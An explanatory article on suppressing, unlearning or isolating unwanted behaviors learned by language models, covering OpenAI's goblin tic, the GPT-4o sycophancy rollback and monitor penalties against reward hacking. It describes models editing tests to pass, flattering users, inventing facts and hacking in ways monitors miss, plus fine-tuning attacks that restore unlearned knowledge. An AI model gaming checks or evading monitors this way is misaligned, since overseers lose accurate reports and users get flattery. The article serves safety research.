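# Suppress, erase or isolate: three ways to deal with a bad behavior an AI model has learned

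## The three strategies and how their success is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from text and from practice on tasks. Some of what they learn is unwelcome, such as a verbal tic, a way of cheating, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. A developer can respond in three broad ways. Suppressing the behavior means penalizing it while the model is still in training. Erasing it means changing the finished model so that it no longer has the behavior. Isolating it means steering the behavior into a separable part of the model and removing that part before anyone uses the model.

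Suppose a company trains a model to fix bugs by giving it a faulty program and a file of tests, and rewarding it when every test passes. On one attempt, the model leaves the bug alone and edits the tests so that they pass whatever the program does. It still earns the reward, so training makes it more likely to do the same thing again. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning reward through a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Real coding models do similar things. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "test-oracle tampering", which covers changes to tests and expected outputs, among the shortcuts open to them. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that frontier models usually begin a hard problem honestly, then search the project's history for the answer when they get stuck.

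### How training changes a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its *weights*, which together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). The *loss* measures how bad the predictions are. It is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step the training software computes the *gradient*, which shows for every weight the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and then moves the weight a little the other way:

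$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss on the current batch of examples, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size.

*Pretraining* applies this procedure to an enormous body of general text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts instead of copying text, a program or another model scores them, and the updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can also add an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they can train, switch off or delete separately from the rest.

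Knowledge in a model is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, as Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, so a change aimed at one piece can disturb unrelated ones. The tampering habit is spread out in the same way, so the company cannot look it up and delete it.

### What each strategy would do to the coding model

To penalize tampering, the company needs a *monitor*, a program or second model that flags outputs that seem to contain the unwanted behavior. Each flagged attempt loses reward, so the updates make the behavior less likely. But the penalty applies only to what the monitor catches. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, ran an experiment close to the imagined case. Their model solved arithmetic puzzles and returned both a solution and the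 test for it. The monitor could detect only one hack, replacing the test with one that trivially passes. Penalizing that hack eliminated it, but in about 26% of attempts the model now deleted the part of the test that enforced the puzzle's rules.

To erase the habit, the company would collect two sets of examples after training: *forget data* (here, transcripts of tampering) and *retain data* (here, honest repairs). The simplest method fine-tunes the model on both. It reverses the sign of the update on the forget data, which raises the loss there, and uses ordinary updates on the retain data to keep the loss low. Researchers usually call such methods unlearning.

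Isolation starts before reinforcement learning, when the company attaches an adapter reserved for cheating. Tampering still earns its full reward, but updates from flagged attempts can change only that adapter. This technique is called *gradient routing*. At the end, the company deletes the adapter, a step called *ablation*. In a short talk, *Gradient Routing*, Turner (2024) explained that a penalty can create an incentive for a model to keep a capability without showing it, so the alternative is to "let it happen" and control where in the network it happens. When Ward and colleagues trained their puzzle model this way, every kind of hacking fell to nearly zero after ablation.

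### What remains in the weights

These names describe what the developer does and don't guarantee a particular result in the model. The unwanted behavior may be gone, or it may be *latent*, meaning that it doesn't appear in ordinary tests but a cue, a prompt or a little further training can bring it back. For example, a coding model penalized for tampering could still tamper on a kind of task that the monitor never covered.

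A method meant to erase a behavior may only suppress it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a test of five widely used unlearning methods on a model with 3 billion weights. The experimenters then fine-tuned the resulting models on 10% or 30% of the data they were meant to forget, and much of the rest came back too. In most of the models, the knowledge returned even after training on harmless material.

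Shankar and colleagues distinguish three depths of removal. In behavioral suppression, the model merely stops giving the unwanted answers under normal prompting. In the intermediate case, the internal traces are weaker but still there. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one that never trained on the material, and none of the methods in their survey achieves this.

Overuse of the term "machine unlearning" makes the problem harder to see. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out that common tests count any failure to produce the reference answer as success. A model that refuses every question would pass, even though a model that had never seen the data might still infer some of the answers. They would reserve the term for removing the influence of an exactly specified set of training examples, with a retrained model as the check.

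*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes a different distinction, between removing the effect of particular examples and removing the whole behavior that those examples illustrate. Suppose the coding model tampered in 5,000 training attempts and the company has found 200 of them. Perfectly removing the effect of those 200 would produce the model that training without them would have produced. That model would still have learned from the other 4,800, so it would almost certainly tamper too. The company wants the model that training without any of the 5,000 would have produced.

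### The four measures

Outputs alone cannot show whether a behavior is latent or absent, so experimenters retrain the model on the unwanted material and measure its *relearning speed*, which is how much further training brings the behavior back to a chosen level. That level is usually the loss or test score of an untreated model, and experimenters count the training in steps or tokens.

Suppose an untreated model answers 70 of 100 four-option biology questions correctly. Two treated copies, A and B, each answer 26 correctly, about what guessing would give, so the forget test does not distinguish them. The experimenter then fine-tunes both on the same biology text with the same settings. Model A answers 70 correctly again after 50 steps, and model B does so after 350. Most likely, A still held most of the knowledge and the new training restored access to it, while B had to learn the subject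 from the text.

The scores here are invented, but the step counts come from a real experiment. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia, then measured how much training on biology each needed to match an untreated model's loss on that subject. A model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the data it is meant to forget, needed 50 steps, or 13 million tokens. A model that had never trained on articles about biology or its neighboring sciences needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens.

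A model can also relearn slowly because the treatment damaged it in general. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that models whose general behavior had collapsed recovered little of the forgotten material, while a model treated with RMU, whose general behavior had changed much less, regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy. To account for this, Shilov and colleagues compared their treated model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general ability.

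Measuring resistance to a deliberate *fine-tuning attack* involves the same kind of training but assumes an opponent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can choose the data, learning rate and duration that work best. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) therefore ran attacks at several learning rates and judged each model by the most successful one. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) searched for the settings that restored the knowledge with the fewest tokens. One experiment often provides both this measure and relearning speed, which differ in how hard the experimenter tried to break the remedy.

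*Capability cost* is how much the remedy weakens wanted abilities and how much computing it adds. Experimenters measure the model's loss on ordinary text it has not seen and its scores on unrelated subjects. They also test the subject closest to the targeted one, because it is the most likely to be harmed. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, targeted medicine and checked biology. A drop in quality can also be expressed as an equivalent cut in training compute. The isolation method of Shilov and colleagues made their model slightly worse on general text, about as much as a 5% cut would have. For the coding model, the natural measure would be the share of bugs it still fixes honestly.

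Testers use several probes to find out what stays latent in the model. They rephrase the questions, put worked examples in the prompt, add cues from the original training, or use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Finding nothing with any of these probes is still only weak evidence that nothing remains. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes one unlearned model from which prompt attacks, jailbreaks and helpful context recovered nothing. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision and sometimes exposes hidden knowledge, also recovered nothing, but further training brought the knowledge back.

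### The filtered model as the standard of comparison

A count of 350 steps is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps a model with no trace of the knowledge would need. *Data filtering* provides this baseline. The developer leaves the unwanted material out of training from the start, so anything the model learns about it in later fine-tuning is new, to the extent that the filter was complete. A treated model that relearns at the same pace behaves, in this respect, like one that never had the knowledge. If a filtered model needs 350 steps, model A, which needs 50, relearns seven times as fast as the baseline.

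Matching the filtered model's answers is a much weaker result than matching how slowly it relearns the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary model until its outputs were almost identical to those of a perfectly filtered one, on both wanted and unwanted material, but it still relearned the unwanted material much faster.

Even a filtered model can eventually be taught the missing subject, because filtering leaves its ability to learn intact. The model still has its grammar, its general knowledge and whatever it knows of related subjects, and fine-tuning is the same process that would have taught it the missing subject originally. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such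 text, which the team called "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. They guess that a lack of good training material would limit an attacker more than a lack of computing power. The models could also use the missing information when a tester put it in the prompt.

Other filtered models relearn what was filtered out from far less data. The largest one that Glarou and Jaggi trained, with about a billion weights, needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Part of the difference between the two results probably comes from how each team measured relearning. Predicting medical prose depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, whereas O'Brien's team scored answers to exam questions. Raw token counts are therefore hard to compare across experiments. Glarou and Jaggi divide each of their counts by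 the count for a filtered model of the same size, so filtering always scores 1.00. Other methods can score higher, and their own scored about 20 at the largest size.

### Behavior, capability and the weight of evidence on knowledge

A capability is something a model can do, while a behavior here is something it *tends* to do, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) and other recent work call a propensity. The two need different treatment. The coding model should keep its ability to edit test files, because programmers have good reasons to update their tests, but the company wants to change when the model does it. Success against hazardous knowledge means that the model cannot give the answer, while success against tampering means that it does not tamper under any prompt, although it could.

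Much of the precise evidence on relearning concerns knowledge, largely because knowledge allows a filtered reference. Facts about a virus come from a limited set of documents, which a developer can find and leave out of training, and exam questions about those facts have right answers. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition of unlearning to cases where such a set of examples exists. Tendencies may be harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues note that when other teams removed toxic and harmful text from training data, the models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a propensity such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge, so it can emerge without the removed documents. This hypothesis fits the coding model, which learned to tamper through trial and error under a flawed reward, without needing documents that described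 tampering.

The closest substitute for a filtered reference is a model trained only on honest attempts. Ward and colleagues had one for an experiment on recorded coding sessions because they could remove every session that contained a hack. A developer whose monitor misses some hacks cannot train such a model.

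## The goblin habit in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

A flawed reward can teach a coding model to tamper with tests. OpenAI had a mostly harmless version of this problem when its GPT-5 models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful style. The case is a good first example because the behavior is easy to count with a word search, and because OpenAI tried four remedies at different points between the training data and the user.

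### How OpenAI found the cause

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. It gives no base rate, so these figures don't show how often users saw the words. The team did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

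A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise. This time the analysis found that the words were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Selecting it added a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed ahead of the conversation, which asked for "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses.

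The prompt alone could explain part of the gap, since a playful prompt encourages playful words. To check whether training had added to it, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. Among the several reward signals used in this training, the one designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That percentage does not measure the size of the bonus, but even a small bonus can be enough if it is consistent, because reinforcement learning applies it repeatedly.

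### The feedback loop

Suppose the model, under the Nerdy prompt, writes several answers to a question about a memory leak, and one compares the leak to a goblin hoarding coins. That answer gets the highest reward for playfulness. The training update then makes the whole answer more likely, including the word "goblin", because the score doesn't separate the playful tone from the word that conveyed it. In the next round, more of the sampled answers mention goblins, so more of them can be rewarded.

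The loop continues in a second kind of training, supervised fine-tuning, in which developers often give a model its own outputs as examples to copy. When some of those outputs contain the tic, the model learns to produce it more often, so the next batch of outputs contains even more of it. OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as similar tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

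Supervised fine-tuning can preserve the habit without the original reward, because a model learns to copy its examples. It may also spread the habit beyond the Nerdy prompt. If answers written under that prompt enter the dataset without it, the next model learns to mention goblins in ordinary conversation. OpenAI does not say which prompts accompanied the reused answers.

### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

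OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also learned to mention goblins more often without it. When the company tracked the words during training, mentions grew by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt. As an invented example, mentions might rise from 100 to 300 per 10,000 answers with the prompt and from 1 to 3 without it. Answers without the prompt made up 97.5% of ChatGPT's output, so even a low rate there produced a third of all goblin mentions.

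OpenAI cautiously concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to everything else. Some other part of training could instead have raised both rates together. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would help show which explanation is right, but OpenAI reports no such run. The audit of the rewards still makes transfer more likely.

In a controlled experiment reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to say "goblin". They collected answers containing the word, then fine-tuned separate copies of each model on the same answers under different system prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under the training prompt and in 39.4% under others, which included a noir detective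 prompt and the sentence OpenAI uses in Codex to forbid mentions of goblins. The habit spread less when the training prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The goblin rate was then about 62 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others, compared with 17 points for the helpful assistant prompt.

Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays when no prompt asks for anything else. They think this persona also influences the model's behavior under more specific prompts. If so, training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default would change the persona's shared influence, and the change would show up under all prompts. They measured closeness by comparing the model's average internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no prompt. Across four behaviors and 15 training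 prompts, greater distance from the default went with narrower spread, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The nerdy sentence mostly confined the habit in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but the full Nerdy prompt failed to confine it at OpenAI. Training history may explain some of the difference. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to mention goblins in two stages, first with no system prompt and then under one of three specific prompts. The second stage alone produced goblins in 63.8% of answers under its own prompt and 0.4% elsewhere. After both stages, the rates were 72.8% and 68.0%. The first stage had already brought the rate elsewhere to 46.4%, and the second added about 22 points under prompts it never used. OpenAI's models went through something similar if earlier supervised data had already taught them to use creature words in ordinary answers.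 The comparison is loose, because OpenAI also used reinforcement learning and its models were far larger.

Zhao and colleagues limited the spread by adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers under the default prompt. Qwen3-4B still mentioned goblins in 61.0% of answers under the helpful-assistant prompt, but in only 4.5% elsewhere. Confining a behavior to a context in this way is weaker than confining it to a removable part of the network, because anyone who supplies the right prompt gets the behavior back.

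### Which remedies acted on the cause

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. The model itself had not changed, but users no longer had the prompt that most often triggered the habit, so the remedy only hid the habit in GPT-5.4.

OpenAI also made two changes to training that acted on the cause. It removed the reward signal that favored creature words, which breaks the loop at its start, and it filtered training data containing those words, which keeps one model's habit from passing to the next through reused outputs. These changes help prevent the habit but don't penalize it or remove it from a model that already has it, so they could help only models that OpenAI trained afterward.

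Filtering is also easier here than for most behaviors, since a word search finds the examples. But a crude filter would also remove good data, such as legitimate mentions of frogs. The habit also extended beyond the two words the team first noticed, to animals such as raccoons and pigeons, so a model trained on the filtered data could still learn to make whimsical comparisons with some other animal.

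OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the habit. The model was released without a Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy left out of the comparison. This is the clearest evidence that the habit no longer depended on its original prompt, so retiring the personality could not remove the habit from GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction to the tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and also covers all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Gizmodo reported on the instruction while its purpose was still unclear. It also described a Google employee's chat logs, in which an agent running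 on GPT-5.5 used "goblin" in several messages in one day.

The instruction suppresses the habit by changing the model's input, without any training. The weights stay the same, so the habit is still latent in the model. OpenAI published a command that removes the goblin line from Codex's instructions, for users who want the model to mention such creatures again.

Such a prohibition can also fail while it is in place. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems whose grader it could cheat. The model then cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade reward hacking. OpenAI gives no rates for the goblin habit with and without the Codex instruction, so it is unknown how well the instruction worked.

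### Reports on later models

The two changes to training should affect models that began training after the spring of 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and offers a prompt that bans "delve", "leverage", certain contrasts and other stock expressions. The list includes no creatures, which fits with the goblins having faded, but it's weak evidence because a prompting guide covers the complaints its writers thought most useful to address.

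Outside measurements don't fill the gap. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 1, 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. The user reports they collected on Astra concern dense wording and repeated explanations. The paper also cautions that a list of banned words can change the surface of a text without changing the judgments behind it. The prompt suggested as a remedy for Astra's stock phrases repeats the Codex instruction with different words.

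### The GPT-4o rollback

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI dealt with a more serious habit by going back to an older model. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to be markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) again points to the rewards. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was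 slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, a stopgap much like the later Codex instruction. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. That replaced the weights, so whatever the update had taught the model was gone from the version people used. In this respect the older version resembles a filtered model, because it had never gone through the training in question. The rollback also removed everything else in the update, including attempts to make better use of memory and fresher data.

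Restoring the old version may not have removed the sycophantic tendency. OpenAI believes the main reward had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, the older model may have had a suppressed form of it. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised further changes to its training methods and system prompts to steer models away from the behavior. Complaints continued. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* reports that some users think the problem is as bad as ever, though its reporter's five tests suggested otherwise.

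A rollback works when a company catches the problem within days and has a good version to return to. The goblin habit grew over several model generations, and OpenAI suspects it may have started before GPT-5.1. Returning to a version without the habit would have meant losing months of progress in the models' other abilities.

### What OpenAI did not measure

Neither account reports how quickly a model relearns the behavior. For the goblins, OpenAI could test this by taking a model trained after the cleanup, fine-tuning it on answers with creature metaphors, and comparing it with an older model without the habit that gets the same fine-tuning. The habit's starting date is uncertain, so it is hard to say which older model to use.

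OpenAI also didn't test either remedy against deliberate fine-tuning, and it gives no figure for any loss of quality from the filtering or from removing the reward. For sycophancy, the nearest thing to a relearning test is the faulty update itself, in which one round of training with a changed mix of rewards made the older GPT-4o sycophantic. The same changes would presumably do it again. OpenAI does not say how many training steps that round took.

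## Penalizing reward hacking during reinforcement learning

OpenAI could remove the reward behind the goblin habit because the models did not need it. A coding model needs its reward for passing tests, so the developer has to keep that reward and penalize attempts that a monitor flags. A penalty can also work in pretraining, but it is easy to add in reinforcement learning, where every attempt already gets a score.

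### How a penalty enters the training update

A common method for this kind of training is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The model answers the same problem several times, a program scores each answer, and the training software compares each score with the group's average. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring, give the formula:

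$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers, $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, std is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. $A_i$ is the answer's *advantage*. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

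In the example below, code earns a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3.0 for passing its tests. The model has written four answers to one problem, and the monitor subtracts 3.0 from the reward of any answer it flags.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward if the hack is flagged | Advantage if the hack is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, correct | 3.5 | +1.00 | 3.5 | +1.73 |
| Hack | 3.5 | +1.00 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
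| Honest, wrong | 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Honest, wrong | 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −0.58 |

Without the penalty, the average reward is 2.0, and training encourages the hack as much as the correct solution. With the penalty, the average falls to 1.25, and training discourages the hack as much as an honest failure and encourages the correct solution more than before. The monitor can also make things worse if it misses the hack and flags the correct solution by mistake. The hack then becomes the only success in the group and gets the +1.73.

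### Simple penalties on three tasks

The scoring in the example comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on three tasks, with 16 answers to each of 16 problems at every step. They ran each set-up with ten different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. The model answered without writing out any reasoning first.

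Each task had a loophole, and no prompt told the model to use it. In the coding task, the model could define its own version of the function meant to test its code. In the medical task, a patient's question ended with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. An answer earned 1.0 for agreeing with a physician and 0.5 for being wrong but agreeing with the patient, so the hack was sycophancy. In the third task, the model wrote short biographies, and the score gave double weight to the number of facts, so the hack was to invent facts.

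Wong and colleagues count a coding run as hacked if hacks came to outnumber correct answers or if the rate of correct answers fell below half its starting value. All ten coding runs without a monitor counted as hacked. In the team's earlier post on the coding task, *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers before training, and hacked on 79% of the test problems after training.

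The 2026 experiments used two kinds of monitor. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The probe for the coding task was trained on examples of deception and sycophancy unrelated to the task. A *judge* is a second language model that reads the answer and rates it. The main judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, was given a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole.

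Simple penalties mostly failed. With either monitor, models still hacked in most coding runs. Models trained against the judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, slightly more than the untrained model and far fewer than models trained without the loophole. Models trained against the probe did slightly worse than the untrained model, so the penalty kept them from gaining the coding skill they were meant to learn. On the medical task, the judge reduced sycophancy somewhat and the probe did not. Neither monitor helped with the biographies.

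As training went on, the monitors missed more of the hacks. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) had already found that penalizing a model for what a monitor flags can leave the model still misbehaving without the monitor catching it.

A probe trained on examples of the actual hack did much better, but a developer has to let the model hack first to get those examples. Wong and colleagues collected them from three unmonitored coding runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model didn't hack in any of them. The probe also suppressed hacking with new seeds, though less reliably.

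### Random and systematic errors

Wong and colleagues tested how accurate a monitor has to be by building artificial monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy. They did this by reversing a random share of the true labels, which they had because they knew the loophole. For comparison, the real judge was 86% accurate on a set of sample answers before training, and the probe was 76% accurate. The 90% and 70% artificial monitors matched or beat real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, both at preventing hacks and at preserving coding skill.

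The artificial monitors differ from the real ones in the kind of error they make. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer deserves the reward, and systematic if it also depends on something else in the question or the answer. A model can learn to write answers that trigger systematic errors, but it can't do the same with random errors, because all answers that don't deserve the reward are equally likely to trigger one.

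Random errors therefore weaken the penalty without changing its direction. If a monitor is right with probability $a$, a hack loses $3a$ on average and an honest answer loses $3(1-a)$. The difference is 2.4 at 90% accuracy, 1.2 at 70% and zero at 50%. Gupta and Joshi give the general rule for a scoring program that makes random errors. If it accepts a share $\rho^+$ of bad answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of good ones, the useful signal is multiplied by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. As long as that factor is positive, learning slows down but still goes in the right direction.

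Whether hacking pays also depends on how often honest work succeeds. Wong and colleagues compare the two for the 90% monitor, using the 35% of problems that the model was solving, on average, when hacking usually broke out. Their figures follow from the scoring rules:

$$\text{hack: } 3.0 + 0.5 - 0.9 \times 3.0 = 0.8$$

$$\text{honest attempt: } 0.35 \times 3.0 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3.0 = 1.25$$

The last term in the second line assumes that a tenth of all honest attempts, including failed ones, trigger false alarms. With these numbers, honest work gets a higher reward on average, so training should favor it.

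The same calculation for the 70% monitor gives 1.40 for a hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt, so training should favor hacking. For the real judge, which caught 67% of the sample hacks and flagged 3.5% of the other answers, the two values are almost equal, at 1.48 and 1.45. The judge should therefore have restrained hacking better than the random 70% monitor, but it did no better. The most likely reason is that its error rates were measured on answers collected beforehand. Its errors were systematic, so those rates could get worse as the model's answers changed, while the random monitor's rates stayed fixed.

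Single runs can differ from these averages. In the 2025 experiments, which used three seeds per set-up, a penalty from a perfect monitor kept hacking near zero. With the random 90% monitor, the model learned to hack in one of the three runs, which brought the average hacking rate to 15%. With the 70% monitor, the hacking rate never rose above 20% in any penalty run, although hacking should have increased the average reward. Less accurate monitors did reliably reduce coding skill, because they penalize honest answers more often and the penalty doesn't show which part of an answer triggered it.

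Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors in a more controlled setting. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using an answer checker with deliberate faults. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result, and most systematic rejections of correct answers had a similar effect. Systematically accepting wrong answers did much more harm. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a checker without faults. Answers with that word tended to include code the model could not run, followed by made-up output, so training reinforced this habit. A fault could do this much damage even if it affected few answers at the start.

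A hack that the monitor misses corresponds to a wrongly accepted answer, and a false alarm corresponds to a wrongly rejected one. The arithmetic results therefore suggest that a developer should worry more about kinds of hacks that the monitor consistently misses than about false alarms.

Training can also tolerate only so many random errors in the rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test with the rewards for 40% of its training questions reversed, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

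### How strong the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty from half to twice the reward for correct code. They also changed how readily the monitor flagged an answer, and tried penalties proportional to the monitor's score. To compare the designs, they divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. Reward hacking occurred in fewer runs when this ratio was larger, with a correlation of −0.65.

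Small or rare penalties did not reduce hacking. Size matters because with a penalty of 1.5 instead of 3.0, a hack still earns more on average than an honest attempt (2.15 versus 1.40), even when the monitor catches 90% of hacks.

Large and frequent penalties caused a different problem. When the monitor determines most of the reward, an unflagged answer scores well relative to its group whether or not it solves the problem. In 40% of the runs with a double-sized, proportional penalty, the model ended up giving only wrong answers. Heavier penalties also tended to make the probes less reliable. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never took up hacking, but by the end the probe had become much worse at recognizing hacks, which a developer could not have noticed from the model's answers alone.

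A gentler option is *screening*, which drops flagged answers from the update without penalizing them. This removed the pressure that had made the probes less reliable, but the model still learned to hack in some runs, including four of ten with a perfect monitor. Wong and colleagues had counted an answer as a hack only if it both replaced the test function and failed the real tests. The monitor therefore let through answers that replaced the function but also solved the problem. These earned full reward, so replacing the function became more common. A penalty works better here because it pushes the model away from both the hack and whatever usually accompanies it.

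### Why easier problems helped

Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problems, using three training sets of 992 problems each, of which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49%. Without any monitor, the model hacked in every run on the hardest set but in only 60% of runs on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set, and the models trained on that set scored about 4 percentage points higher on the same test problems.

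This may be because of how advantages are calculated. When the model cannot solve a problem honestly, a single hack among four answers is the only success and gets an advantage of +1.73. If the other three answers are correct, all four earn a reward of 3.5, so every advantage is zero and the hack is not reinforced.

Easier problems also make an imperfect monitor more useful. If the model solves a share $s$ of problems honestly, then under the same assumptions honest work earns more reward than hacking once the monitor's accuracy exceeds $1 - s/2$. The success rates before training give thresholds of 90%, 81% and about 76% for the three sets.

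When Wong and colleagues doubled the training on the easiest set to 800 steps, the hacking rates barely changed, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking. But developers often train on hard problems because the model can't solve them yet, and replacing them with easier ones defeats part of the purpose of the training.

### The improved designs

For the medical and biography tasks, Wong and colleagues combined what they had learned. They made the monitors flag more answers, replaced the hardest problems with easier ones, switched to a stronger judge, and used the probes for screening instead of penalties. The table shows the change in the hacking rate, in percentage points, compared with training without a monitor.

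| Task | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biography | Probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biography | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In the medical task, the improved probe and the improved judge both reduced sycophancy to the rate of models trained without the loophole. The probe lowered medical accuracy by 1.2 points, while the judge did not lower it. The improved judge also fully suppressed the hack in the biography task, but the biographies were less accurate than those of models trained without the loophole. The reference text supported 32% of the factual claims after training with the judge, compared with 49% after training without the loophole, 23% before training, and 11% after training with the loophole but no monitor.

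The medical probe shows that screening can tolerate more false alarms than a penalty can. At its original setting, the probe caught 18% of the sycophantic answers in a sample and flagged 10% of the others. At its new setting, it caught 75% but also flagged 48% of the others. Penalizing every flagged answer would have punished a lot of honest work, whereas screening only left those answers out of the update. The biography probe did badly because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during training.

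In the coding task, a stronger judge, GLM 5.1, was no more accurate than the Qwen3 judge on the sample answers (85% versus 86%). But models trained against GLM 5.1 hacked less and solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3. A judge has to read all 256 answers at every step, about 100,000 over a full run, so using a larger one adds to the cost of training.

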